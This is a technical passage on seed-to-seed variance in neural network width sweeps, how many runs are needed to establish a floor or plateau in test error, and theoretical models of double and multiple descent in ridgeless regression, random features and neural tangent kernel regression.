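A network's test error depends on its initial weights, the order of the training examples, any random crops and flips, and which examples ended up in the training and test sets. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these effects separately on five tasks, including tasks involving photographs, text and protein fragments. For each source of variation, they did 200 training runs, changing only that source. To vary the data, they drew a new training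 set from the available examples with replacement and tested on examples left out of the draw.

Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Most width sweeps vary only the seed, so their error bars leave out the largest source of variance.

The finite test set accounts for most of the remaining variation between runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same recipe. The average accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation between runs was 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

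Jordan then asked whether the lucky networks were any better. Each test image i has its own error rate εᵢ, the share of runs that get it wrong. If a network's mistakes on different images were independent, like tosses of 10,000 differently weighted coins, the variance of its test error would be

(1/n²) · Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of test images. This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of the measured 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of new images, and got a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. A thousand ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet gave a similar figure, 0.034.

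So the seed affects a network's real quality much less than its score on a particular test set, at least when training runs to convergence. After only 4 epochs, the scatter was 0.56 points, and Jordan estimated that 0.52 points of it would persist on new images. Scatter also stayed large when the test images came from a different source than the training images. If some widths in a sweep have not finished training, seeds can therefore differ in real quality at those widths and hardly at all at the others.

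The usual error bar on a test accuracy is a poor estimate of the scatter between runs. It treats every image as equally uncertain, which for Jordan's networks gives √(0.944 × 0.056 / 10,000), or 0.23 points. Networks trained in the same way tend to fail on the same images, so their accuracies differ by less than that. The error bar can also be too small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports retraining a language model with the same recipe and new seeds, and finding a spread about twice the usual error bar.

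Holding some of the random choices fixed does not remove the variation between runs. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the starting weights produces the full variation, and Jordan repeated the experiment and found the same, although the result depended on how long training lasted.

### How many runs does it take?

Suppose that two widths differ in true error by d, and that single runs at each have standard deviation s. With n runs per width, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. To pass that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting d = 2.80 · s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

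n ≈ 15.7 s²/d² runs per width.

For s = 0.2 and d = 0.1 points, n is 63. Because n grows with the square of s/d, it depends heavily on the scatter between runs. Jordan's networks have relatively little scatter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) analyses a noisier case, a public collection of 1,000 copies of one small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seeds. Their average accuracy was 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points.

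| Standard deviation of single runs | d = 0.5 points | d = 0.2 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points (close to Jordan's ResNets) | 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.2 points | 3 | 16 | 63 |
| 1.36 points (the 1,000-seed collection) | 117 | 726 | 2,904 |

The smallest entries are too optimistic, because the formula treats s as known and nobody can estimate it well from two or three runs.

These counts are for one comparison, but showing a floor takes two, because the error has to be higher at both narrower and wider widths. If each comparison succeeds 80% of the time, both succeed only about 70% of the time.

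Too few runs can hide a large effect. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares a training method with four baselines. In one noisy environment, a test with 5 seeds found no significant difference, but with 15 seeds the method differed clearly from every baseline. By resampling the original 5 seeds, the researchers estimated that a test would detect a 1.5-fold difference with probability 0.33 at 5 seeds, 0.69 at 10 and 0.84 at 15.

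With only one run at each width, two results must differ by more than 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations to exceed ordinary variation between seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies this rule to speech models. With Jordan's standard deviation, the required gap is about 0.4 points. In the speech experiments, detecting one particular difference took five seeds in one setting and one in another, so a standard deviation borrowed from another experiment is unreliable. Near the interpolation threshold, where decision boundaries change from run to run, the standard deviation can be much larger than in wide networks, so an experimenter should measure it at several widths.

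Variation between runs can also be lopsided. In the 1,000-seed collection, the worst tenth of the runs were at least 2 points below the median accuracy, and the worst was 8 points below. If a run as bad as the worst is among five at one width, it adds about 1.6 points to the average error there, which makes the neighbouring width look like a floor. A small pilot will usually miss these runs, since ten seeds include none of the worst 5% about 60% of the time. Knopov and Shvai simulated using pilots of five runs per group to plan a larger experiment. Two-thirds of the pilots led to plans with too few runs. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance mostly fixed this but required more runs.

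### Shared data and paired comparisons

Sweeps normally test every width on the same images, so an unusually hard test set raises the error at every width by roughly the same amount and has little effect on the differences between widths. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, splits the variance of a score into parts due to the training seed, the test map, the combination of seed and map, and leftover noise. When every agent faces the same maps, the part due to the map alone cancels in a comparison.

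Any tendency of particular images to suit particular widths doesn't cancel. Knopov and Shvai point out that this effect does not shrink with more runs or show up in the scatter between seeds. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of an error differs by 0.3 between two widths on 4% of images, in either direction, and is the same on the rest. On 10,000 images, the difference between the widths then has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.3² / 10,000), or 0.06 percentage points, even with infinitely many seeds at both. A floor 0.1 points deep would be less than two standard errors from zero. More seeds would confirm that the floor exists on these images, but establishing that it exists on others would require more images.

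The same problem arises with the training set. Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for the variance of an average over k runs that share some fixed choice, such as the training sample:

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV.

V is the variance of one run, and ρ is the average correlation between runs that the shared choice creates. If ρ is 0.2, the average of 100 runs has a variance of 0.21V, about the same as the average of five independent runs. In their experiments, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were never much better than two independent repeats, each with a new data split and newly tuned settings. Varying every source except the tuning came much closer to the ideal, and took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070.

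In a careful sweep, the experimenter would therefore draw a new training sample for each repeat, use it at every width, and analyse the difference between two widths within each repeat. If these differences have standard deviation s_D, the number of repeats needed is about 7.85 s_D²/d². *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating s_D from a pilot of about ten seeds. If results at the two widths have a correlation of 0.5 across repeats, pairing them this way cuts the earlier count from 63 to 32.

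Reusing the same seed number across widths probably helps little on its own. Networks of different widths have differently shaped weights, so the same seed does not give them matching initial weights. Even when two training methods were applied to the same network, Knopov and Shvai found that the correlation between the methods' per-image scores was 0.878 when runs shared a seed and 0.876 when they did not.

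| Source of scatter | What reduces it | What sharing it across widths does |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | More seeds | Almost nothing |
| Data order, crops and flips | More seeds | Probably little |
| Training sample | Repeats on new samples | Cancels the part common to all widths |
| Test set | More test images | Cancels the part common to all widths |

### Confidence bands, and what a plateau has to show

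Published curves often have a shaded band around the average, which may show either one standard deviation of the runs or a 95% confidence interval for the average. The standard deviation describes how much single networks vary. To judge whether a dip is real, a reader needs the confidence interval, which is wide when there are few seeds. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), a comparison of language model designs, uses three seeds and so multiplies the standard error by 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. The resulting band extends 2.5 standard deviations of a single run on each side of the average. It would extend 1.2 standard deviations with five seeds and 0.7 with ten.

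Each band's 95% coverage also applies only to its own network width. If the ten bands in a sweep are independent, the chance that they all contain the true values is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To get 95% coverage for the whole curve, one can use 99.5% intervals at each width, which roughly doubles the size of the bands with five seeds.

A plateau is harder to establish than a difference, because a test that finds no difference may have had too few runs. Knopov and Shvai recommend an equivalence test. The experimenter chooses a margin δ in advance, below which a difference would not matter, and concludes that two widths are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −δ and δ. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 17.1 s²/δ² runs per width, where s is the standard deviation between runs. For s = 0.2 and δ = 0.1,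 that is 69 runs.

They applied this to an earlier study by Knopov, which had compared two training methods with two runs of each. Even if the methods had been identical, the test would have had only about a 3% chance of showing that they were equivalent. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken twelve runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference had been as large as the observed one, which was a little over half the margin. By this standard, few published plateaus have enough runs to establish that error is flat, and most show only that the experimenter saw no change.

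### Choosing the best width and the best seed

The lowest point on a curve is usually lowest partly by chance, so its measured error tends to be too low. On a flat curve with ten widths, it is too low by 1.54 standard errors on average, as calculated above. The remedy is to choose the width on one set of held-out images and measure its error on another. Before claiming a floor, it is also sensible to train networks with new seeds at the chosen width and the widths around it. The statistical test should use only those networks, so that the sweep that suggested the floor is not also used to confirm it.

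Jordan's experiment shows that an advantage due to luck on one set of test images can almost disappear on another. He split the CIFAR-10 test set into halves of 5,000 images and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. Given how much the runs varied, those runs must have beaten the average on the first half by about 0.25 points, but they beat it by only 0.02 points on the second.

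Reporting the best of several seeds introduces a similar bias, which can change the shape of the curve. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. Suppose two widths both have a true average error of 6%, but runs have a standard deviation of 0.1 points at one and 0.3 at the other. The best of five would be about 5.88% at the first and 5.65% at the second, a false gap of 0.23 points in favour of the width whose runs vary more. Researchers may also train more narrow networks than wide ones because narrow networks take less compute, and comparing the best of ten narrow networks with the best of three wide ones favours the narrow width.

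### One network or an ensemble?

Seed-averaged error estimates how well a single trained network of a given width will do on average. Ensemble error is the error of the average function that networks of that width learn, and it is also the right measure for someone who plans to run several networks together.

Two recipes can have the same average error but different ensemble error. Jordan weakened the standard CIFAR-10 recipe either by removing 80% of the training images or by removing data augmentation. Both changes brought average accuracy down to about 87.5%. But the networks trained without augmentation varied 3.5 times as much between runs, and a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for an ensemble of the networks trained on less data. Similarly, ensemble error can reach a floor at a width where seed-averaged error is still falling, without either curve being wrong.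 This happened in the CIFAR-10 sweep by Geiger and colleagues.

It is harder to put an error bar on ensemble error, because twenty networks give twenty measurements of the error of a single network but only one of the error of a twenty-network ensemble. Splitting them into four ensembles of five gives some idea of the scatter, although the smaller ensembles keep more of the initialisation variance. The remaining variance is largest at the widths where networks vary most, so it can also change the shape of the curve of error against width.

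### Modular addition: a bend that repeats

*Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) shows how to separate real structure from chance variation, and how far a fitted curve can be trusted. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a prime p. They used eight primes from 23 to 113, fourteen widths from 8 to 128, and three seeds for each combination of prime and width. Half of all possible pairs of numbers formed a fixed test set. Each training step used all the training pairs, so data order did not vary between runs.

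Test loss followed a limiting value plus an exponential in the width h:

L(h) = L∞ + A e^(−ch).

With the standard weight decay, c averaged 0.118, so roughly every six extra units halved the distance to the limit. The formula explained 98.2% to 99.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, compared with 85.7% to 90.6% for a power law with its own limiting value. This decline is much faster than the 1/h law for very wide networks, but the sweep includes networks too narrow to solve the task. Test accuracy reached 90% only at widths of about 27 to 34, which means that much of the fall in loss comes from networks becoming wide enough to learn addition.

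The strongest evidence against the power law is the pattern of deviations from it. If the law were right and the deviations were only noise, the points would fall above and below the curve in random order, forming about eight unbroken runs of points on the same side over fourteen widths. Kam and colleagues found three runs for each of the eight primes, with points below the curve, then above, then below. Chance would rarely produce the same pattern in all eight sweeps. Repetition is also a useful check for floors, because a real floor should reappear at about the same width when the whole sweep is repeated, while a false one should move.

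The exact form of the exponential is less certain. When the researchers replaced h with a power of h, any exponent from 0.75 to 2 fitted about equally well, while c changed 214-fold. Dropping the three widest networks lowered c by 11%, because only those networks covered the flat part of the curve. A tenfold range of widths was enough to reject a power law but not to determine the curve's exact shape.

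Noise explains part of the flattening of the limiting loss L∞ as p grows in Kam and colleagues' results, but not the flattening of loss against width. L∞ fell from 0.0037 at p = 23 to 0.000031 at p = 113, steeply at first and then more slowly among the larger primes. To test whether this slowdown was real, they trained some networks for 50,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed at 100%, but the loss fluctuated, and its highest value was 1.11 to 1.80 times its lowest. The limits for neighbouring large primes differed by factors of only 1.2 to 1.5, so the fluctuations could hide the trend, and Kam and colleagues left those primes out when they fitted the slope. The loss of a finished network therefore depends partly on the step at which training stopped. In a sweep, averaging the loss over several late checkpoints would reduce this scatter.

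### A U-shape that three seeds cannot support

Liu, Yin and Han (2026), in *Useful to Whom?*, found three points that looked like a floor but did not call it one. They were studying which small subsets of training images are most useful, and trained ResNet-18 at 0.5, 1 and 2 times its standard width on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with three seeds per width. Easy images work better when the subset is small, and a varied selection works better when it is large, so they measured the subset size at which the better choice switches.

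In the runs on 64-pixel images, the switch came at 57.1, 53.0 and 59.1 images per class as width increased. The middle width had the lowest value, which would happen a third of the time if width had no effect. Near the switch, the two kinds of subset differed by 0.26 points at half width and 0.70 at double width, with standard deviations of 1.39 and 2.59, so the exact position of the switch was mostly noise. Liu and colleagues concluded that the data establish "neither statistical equivalence nor a U-shaped dependence on width". Test accuracy after training on the full training set, however, rose from 76.4% to 79.4% to 81.9% as width increased. These steps were at least six times the scatter between seeds, so test error had no floor in this range.

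Three seeds were enough where the effect was larger. With less detailed images, doubling the width moved the switch from 57 to 85 images per class. The researchers resampled the three seeds with replacement in all 27 possible ways, using the same draw for both widths and both kinds of subset, and the shift was positive every time.

The paired method also found an effect of width on the full ImageNet with one way of picking easy images. The switch came at 31.7, 34.0 and 38.4 images per class as width rose from half to double, and it took more images at double width than at half width in all three seeds and in every resampled draw. A coarser reading could have mistaken this for a plateau, because all three values fell between the same two tested subset sizes. Resampling three seeds gives only ten distinct combinations, so Liu and colleagues describe the resulting intervals as coarse.

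## Can error reach a floor and rise again in a model that is solved exactly?

Chance differences between seeds cannot create a floor when a formula gives the model's average test error. Linear regression is the simplest such model that can have more parameters than training examples. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) calculated its whole error curve in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Under some conditions, the error falls after the interpolation threshold, reaches a floor and then rises again.

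In the model, each of n training examples has p numbers, called features, and a label. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance σ². In the simplest case the features are independent of one another and all have variance 1. Two ratios then settle the error:

- γ = p/n, the number of features per training example;
- s, the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the sum of the squared true weights divided by σ².

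The interpolation threshold is at γ = 1. Above it, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training labels exactly, and the minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent finds this solution if it starts with all weights at zero. Statisticians call it "ridgeless" because ridge regression approaches it as the penalty strength lambda goes to zero.

### Missed signal and fitted noise

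Excess risk is the mean squared gap between the model's prediction on a new example and the noise-free answer. In units of σ², and for large n and p, it is

γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

s(1 − 1/γ) + 1/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

The full test error is always 1 higher, because new labels are noisy too.

Above the threshold, the term s(1 − 1/γ) is the signal that the model misses. Each training example determines the weights along one direction, so n examples leave p − n directions undetermined, and the minimum-norm rule puts zero weight along those. The examples point in random directions, so on average they capture a share n/p = 1/γ of the signal. That share shrinks as features are added, so the bias grows.

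The term 1/(γ − 1) is variance. A model that matches its training labels exactly must also reproduce their noise, but with more features it can do so with smaller weights. Suppose one training example has a noise of 1 and each of its features equals 1. With a single feature, the model needs a weight of 1 to reproduce the noise. With four features, four weights of 1/4 are enough, and the sum of their squares is 1/4 instead of 1. On a new example the features take new random values, and the average squared error from these weights equals that sum.

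Error has a floor where the two terms balance. The slope of the excess risk is s/γ² − 1/(γ − 1)², which is zero when √s(γ − 1) = γ, so

γ = √s/(√s − 1).

At that point the missed signal is √s and the fitted noise is √s − 1, which gives an excess risk of 2√s − 1. If s is 1 or less, the slope is negative for every γ above 1, and the error falls all the way. With s = 4 the floor is at two features per example:

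| Features per example γ | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 3.71 |
| Infinity | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

As the number of features goes to infinity, the minimum-norm weights are spread so thinly that the model's predictions approach zero. Its excess risk therefore approaches s, the excess risk of a model that always predicts zero.

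The floor lies (√s − 1)² below the limit, so its depth depends heavily on the signal. When s = 1.21, the floor is at γ = 11 and only 0.01 below the limit, too little for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. When s = 100, the floor is at γ = 1.11, just past the threshold, and the excess risk there is 19, compared with a limit of 100.

The floor is real, but it is not the lowest point on the whole curve. Below the threshold the excess risk is γ/(1 − γ), which is less than the floor's value of 3 whenever γ is below 0.75 and goes to zero as γ does. This version of the model assumes, strangely for a neural network, that a handful of features carries the entire signal, so having few features loses nothing.

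### Does adding features resemble adding width?

The data stay the same when a network gets wider, but in the formula above the problem itself gets harder as γ grows. The total signal s stays constant, so if n is fixed, it spreads over more features. With 100 examples, the true answer depends on 200 features at γ = 2 and on 400 at γ = 4. Part of the rise in error after the floor comes from this added difficulty.

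The formula describes a cleaner experiment if p is fixed and n varies. With 200 features and s = 4, the excess risk is 3.33 for 50 examples, 3.00 for 100 and 4.80 for 160, so going from 100 examples to 160 makes the model worse. *Mitigating multiple descents* (Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure that trains on random subsamples of several sizes, compares the results on held-out examples and keeps the best size. Given 160 examples here, it would discard about 60 and bring the excess risk down to about 3. The paper proves that, for large n and p, the procedure's error never rises as the number of examples grows relative to the number of features.

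To imitate a width sweep, one has to fix the data and change only how many features the model may use. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, did this for labels that depend on D independent Gaussian features, of which the model uses p. Their formula is exact for any number of examples. (With 100 examples, 200 features all in use and s = 4, it gives an excess risk of 3.01, so the floor does not depend on taking n and p to infinity.)

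They considered two orders in which features could enter the model. One is random. In the other, which they call "prescient", the features with the largest true weights come first. Their example has 40 training examples, 100 features, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, and the squared weight of feature j is proportional to 1/j². The formula gives these test errors, with the noise included:

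| Features used | Random order | Most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 40 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 53 | 2.34 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When features are added in random order, the error falls at every step past the threshold, and the largest model is the best. When the most useful features are added first, the error past the threshold reaches a floor at 53 features, then rises by half by the time all 100 are included. The last 47 features carry only about 0.5% of the signal, and adding them mostly draws weight away from the features that matter. The best model overall in this order has only 14 features.

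Both columns describe the same data and end at the same model, so the floor comes entirely from the order of the features. Random order looks like the better analogy for width, because a network's hidden units start as random draws from one distribution and are not sorted by usefulness. If the analogy holds, the exactly solved model predicts a steady decline in test error for an ordinary width sweep, at least while training leaves the units roughly as they started.

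Hastie and colleagues have a variant in which growth also reveals more of the signal. The label depends on many features, and the model sees only p of them, which carry a share κ of the signal. The unseen part is an error that the model can't remove, and it also acts as extra noise in the training labels. Above the threshold the excess risk becomes

s(1 − κ) + sκ(1 − 1/γ) + (s(1 − κ) + 1)/(γ − 1).

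Suppose the unseen share is 1/(1 + γ), one of the allowed cases, and s = 4. The excess risk then falls from 5.00 at γ = 2 to 3.80 at γ = 4, reaches a floor of 3.74 near γ = 5.8, and rises to 3.87 at γ = 20. Every model below the threshold does worse than always answering zero, so the best model on the curve is overparameterised, with almost six features per example. The error rises after the floor because the examples can capture only 1/γ of the visible signal. New features keep revealing signal, but the fraction captured shrinks as γ grows, and eventually that loss is larger than the gain.

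In another of their models, the label depends on a few hidden variables, and each feature is a noisy measurement of those variables. Extra features help to average out the measurement noise. For natural choices of the settings, the error falls throughout the overparameterised range and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

The difference arises because independent features compete for the few directions that the data can determine, whereas repeated measurements of the same thing reinforce one another. All the hidden units in a network compute their values from the same input, so the repeated-measurement model is the more natural comparison. It is also consistent with the clones that Doimo and colleagues found in wide networks.

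None of these models covers a network that changes its features during training. Hastie and colleagues limit the link to the lazy regime and warn that feature learning could change the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* puts the same limit on the independent-feature formula, but describes it as useful for isolating one mechanism behind the peak.

### Rises and dips placed at will

Choosing the features as well as their order can produce any number of floors, as Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *Multiple Descent*. They add features to a minimum-norm regression one at a time and choose the distribution of each new feature. For any sequence of ups and downs, such as down, up, down, down, up, they can choose distributions that make the expected error follow it exactly. The result holds from n + 8 features upward, where n is the number of training examples, so it covers almost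 the whole overparameterised range.

Adding an ordinary Gaussian feature with a suitable variance makes the error fall. Adding a feature whose values gather in three narrow clusters, at zero and at equal distances on either side, makes the error rise, and the rise can be made as large as desired.

The rise can be so large because of a rare kind of training set. Each training example has a 1/3 chance of landing in the middle cluster. If all of them do, the feature barely varies in the training data, and the weight the model gives it is mostly noise. Predictions are then far off for the two-thirds of new examples that land in an outer cluster, where the feature's value is huge. With ten training examples, this happens for one training set in 59,049, but moving the outer clusters further away can make the error large enough to raise the average. An experimenter with a few dozen training sets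 would almost certainly miss that part of the rise.

The proof covers labels that are pure noise and labels with a random true signal. Choosing a new feature's distribution can make the error fall, but in the second case only if the signal is weak compared with the noise. Below the threshold, in this setting, adding a feature never lowers the expected error, whatever the feature's distribution.

Test error can fall, rise and fall again even without unusual three-cluster features. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) obtains any number of descents in minimum-norm regression with Gaussian features and noiseless labels by giving the features unequal variances.

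The theorem rules out a general law that more parameters past the threshold always help a minimum-norm fit, so any such law needs assumptions about the features. It is much weaker as a prediction about real networks, because a width sweep does not add a different, specially chosen kind of unit at each width. Chen and colleagues themselves say that complicated curves are rare in practice outside deliberate constructions. They conclude that realistic curves come from a poorly understood interaction between typical data and the inductive biases of the training algorithm. A second dip in a width sweep is mathematically unremarkable, but it still has to pass the tests for chance variation.

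### Does the curve join two different axes?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent comes from a change in what the horizontal axis measures. Their clearest case is the decision tree, which sorts examples into groups called leaves and predicts the average label of each leaf. In its 2018 experiments, Belkin's group first added parameters by growing more leaves on a tree. Once the tree had as many leaves as it could use, they added parameters by averaging several full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two quantities separately. Error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves, and it fell without rising as the number of trees grew. Double descent appeared when they joined the two curves, and switching from leaves to trees earlier moved the peak or removed it.

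They also found two ways to add parameters in linear regression, which seems to have only one. They proved that a minimum-norm fit with p > n features gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n new features, which are the n combinations of the original ones that vary in the training data. So past the threshold the number of fitted weights stays at n, and extra features only improve the set of combinations the model works with. When they varied the two quantities independently on 10,000 MNIST examples, error followed a U-shape as the number of fitted combinations grew and fell steadily as extra features were added. By alternating which one they increased, they could produce several peaks where they chose, including in models that never fit their training data.

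They then replaced the parameter count with a measure of effective parameters. Each model they studied predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels. For a set of inputs, the measure is n, the number of training examples, times the sum of the squared label weights, averaged over those inputs. A method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples gives each of them a weight of 1/k, so the measure is n/k. On new inputs, the measure stopped rising past the peak, and in the regression it fell. When they plotted test error against it, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

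The independent-feature model shows both the force and the limits of this argument. Let e be the effective number of parameters per training example on new inputs. Above the threshold it equals the variance term, 1/(γ − 1), and the excess risk becomes

s/(1 + e) + e.

This is the standard trade-off in which bias falls and variance rises as e grows. At s = 4, test error is lowest at e = 1. Going from 1.25 to 2 to 4 features per example lowers e from 4 to 1 to 1/3, so adding features moves the model backwards along the usual U-shaped curve of error against e. The model overfits just past the threshold, is balanced at the floor, and underfits beyond the floor despite having more parameters.

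The same model still has the lowest error when error is plotted against e, but the curve's two branches do not fully merge. A model with half a feature per example also has e = 1, but its excess risk is 1 instead of 3, because it misses no signal.

The reason is that e measures variance alone. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) points this out and proposes a measure that can include bias. It defines a model's complexity as the size of the ordinary regression that would have the same gap between training and test error. In the paper's example, with 100 training points and up to 300 features, complexity falls once there are more than 100 features, and the model that predicts best is overparameterised but relatively simple by this measure. This supports the main point of Curth and colleagues, that parameter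 counts are misleading past the threshold.

Allerbo and Schön (2026) raise a sharper objection in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*. They argue that effective-parameter measures for new inputs are tied so closely to test error that they can never show a double descent. Their measure does not use the error or the labels. It compares the feature vectors of different inputs and rates a model as complex when they point in nearly unrelated directions. By this measure, random features models still get more complex as they grow, and their error still has a second descent. So the claim that double descent is only an effect of the choice of horizontal axis does not hold for every reasonable definition of complexity.

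Curth and colleagues deliberately left out neural networks, for which the evidence is mixed. Allerbo and Schön repeated the 2018 MNIST experiment, including its reuse of trained weights below the threshold. The second descent began exactly where the reuse stopped, so it may be an artefact of that reuse. On CIFAR-10 they used random starting weights at every width, and double descent in width still appeared. It disappeared when they plotted error against their complexity measure instead of width, because complexity eventually fell as the networks widened.

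*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) extends effective parameters to neural networks. It treats each training step as a small linear update, so a prediction can be written approximately as a weighted sum of training labels. In networks with one hidden layer trained to tell cats from dogs, test error again showed double descent as width increased. The rises and falls coincided with a gap between the complexity the networks used on training images and on new ones. Only width varied in this sweep, so the two-axes account applies only if training itself changes how the network uses extra units once it fits the data.

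## Why can the curve have several peaks or flat steps?

In linear regression, adding a parameter requires adding an input variable. A random features model, in which training fits only the last layer, can gain parameters without any change to the data. Mei and Montanari (2020) derived its error curve in *The generalization error of random features regression* and found one peak. Later work on this and closely related models found additional peaks and long flat stretches.

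### When features equal examples

Take n training examples, each a list of d input numbers. Mei and Montanari place the inputs at random on the surface of a sphere, and the label is a fixed function of the input, with or without noise. Hidden unit i computes

σ(θᵢ · x / √d),

where x is the input, θᵢ is a random direction, and σ is the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that every unit applies. The outputs of the p units are the features, and the model's answer is a weighted sum of them. Ridge regression chooses the weights, so p is both the width and the number of fitted parameters. The formula for the test error is exact when n, p and d all go to infinity in fixed proportion, and simulations at finite sizes agreed closely with it.

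Test error peaks at p = n. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, the peak becomes infinitely high, and beyond it the error falls steadily in every plotted case, reaching its lowest value at infinite width. A well-chosen penalty removes the peak. The floor that Hastie and colleagues found with independent features does not appear, since extra units here only compute more functions of the same d inputs.

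The peak comes from solving n equations in p unknown weights. When p = n, the table of feature values is square, and a large random square table almost always contains some combination of features that barely varies across the training examples. The model then needs huge weights on that combination to match small differences between labels. Suppose two features take the values 1 and 1 on one example and 1 and 1.1 on another, and the labels are 2 and 2.1. The weights 1 and 1 fit exactly. If noise raises the label 2.1 to 2.2, the only exact fit has weights 0 and 2, so a label error of 0.1 changes both weights by 1. With a third feature that takes the values 1 and 0 on the two examples, the smallest adjustment that fits the noisy label changes each weight by less than 0.1.

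In linear regression, label noise alone causes the peak. Mei and Montanari found that random features models have a peak even when the labels contain no noise, and they attribute it to bias. However, they average only over label noise, so their bias includes the variation caused by the random directions θᵢ. Under the definitions used for width sweeps, that variation is initialisation variance, so the noise-free peak is consistent with the view that variance causes the peak.

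### A peak that appears as data grow

D'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting*, varied both n and p in a random features model with a target linear in the inputs. When the signal had twice the variance of the label noise, test error was high along one line, n = p. When the noise had five times the variance of the signal, test error was also high along n = d, so adding data with p fixed above d could produce two peaks. They call the one at n = d the linear peak and the one at n = p the nonlinear peak.

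A width sweep holds n and d fixed, so it never crosses the linear peak. If n is close to d and the labels are noisy, test error stays high even at large widths, and changing the amount of data would give a better network.

The two peaks exist because an activation function behaves like a straight line plus a remainder, and the remainder acts much like random noise that differs from unit to unit. All the straight-line parts depend on the same d input numbers, so they amount to a linear regression with d parameters, which overfits near n = d. The remainders supply further independent directions, up to one per unit, and these run out only at n = p. The balance between the two depends on the degree of linearity,

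r = (E[σ′(z)])² / E[σ(z)²],

where z is a standard normal random number. For ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, the average slope is 1/2 and the average square is 1/2, so r = 0.5. The absolute value has r = 0, the S-shaped function tanh has about 0.92, and a purely linear unit has 1.

| | Linear peak, n = d | Nonlinear peak, n = p |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the variance | Label noise | Label noise and random starting weights |
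| Labels without noise | Vanishes | Remains |
| More nonlinear activation | Shrinks | Grows |
| Stronger ridge penalty | Changes little | Shrinks |
| Ensemble of ten models | Changes little | Shrinks |

A ridge penalty does little to the linear peak because, at n = d, the remainder already acts like one by adding variance to the feature combinations that vary least. Ensembling fails to reduce this peak because all ten models fit the same noisy labels and make nearly the same mistakes in the linear part, so averaging doesn't remove them.

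The peaks also form at different times. Gradient descent learns each combination of features at a speed proportional to that combination's variance, so it learns the combinations that cause the nonlinear peak last. *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) calculates the random features model's error throughout training. At the interpolation threshold, the error first falls, and the peak appears only later.

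D'Ascoli and colleagues also saw both peaks in networks with three layers of trained weights. The networks learned to imitate another network on 196 random inputs, again with five times more noise than signal. Weight decay and ten-seed ensembles mainly weakened the nonlinear peak. On CIFAR-10, the linear peak split into several peaks below n = d, because photographs vary much more along some directions than others.

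### A bump at very large width

Random features models don't train the first layer. The neural tangent kernel accounts for that training, and Adlam and Pennington (2020) calculated the test error of regression with this kernel in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*. Their networks have one hidden layer of width h and p = h(d + 1) parameters, with d weights into each hidden unit and one out of it.

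The kernel is an n × n table of similarities between training examples, and it is the sum of two parts, K₁ from the first-layer weights and K₂ from the last-layer weights. To fit n arbitrary labels without large errors, the table needs n independent rows, and a part built from m weights can supply at most m of them. K₁ has h·d weights, so it can supply all n rows once h·d = n, when the parameter count is about n. K₂ has only h weights, so it can't do so until h = n. If the number of inputs d grows in proportion to n, the parameter count at that width grows as n².

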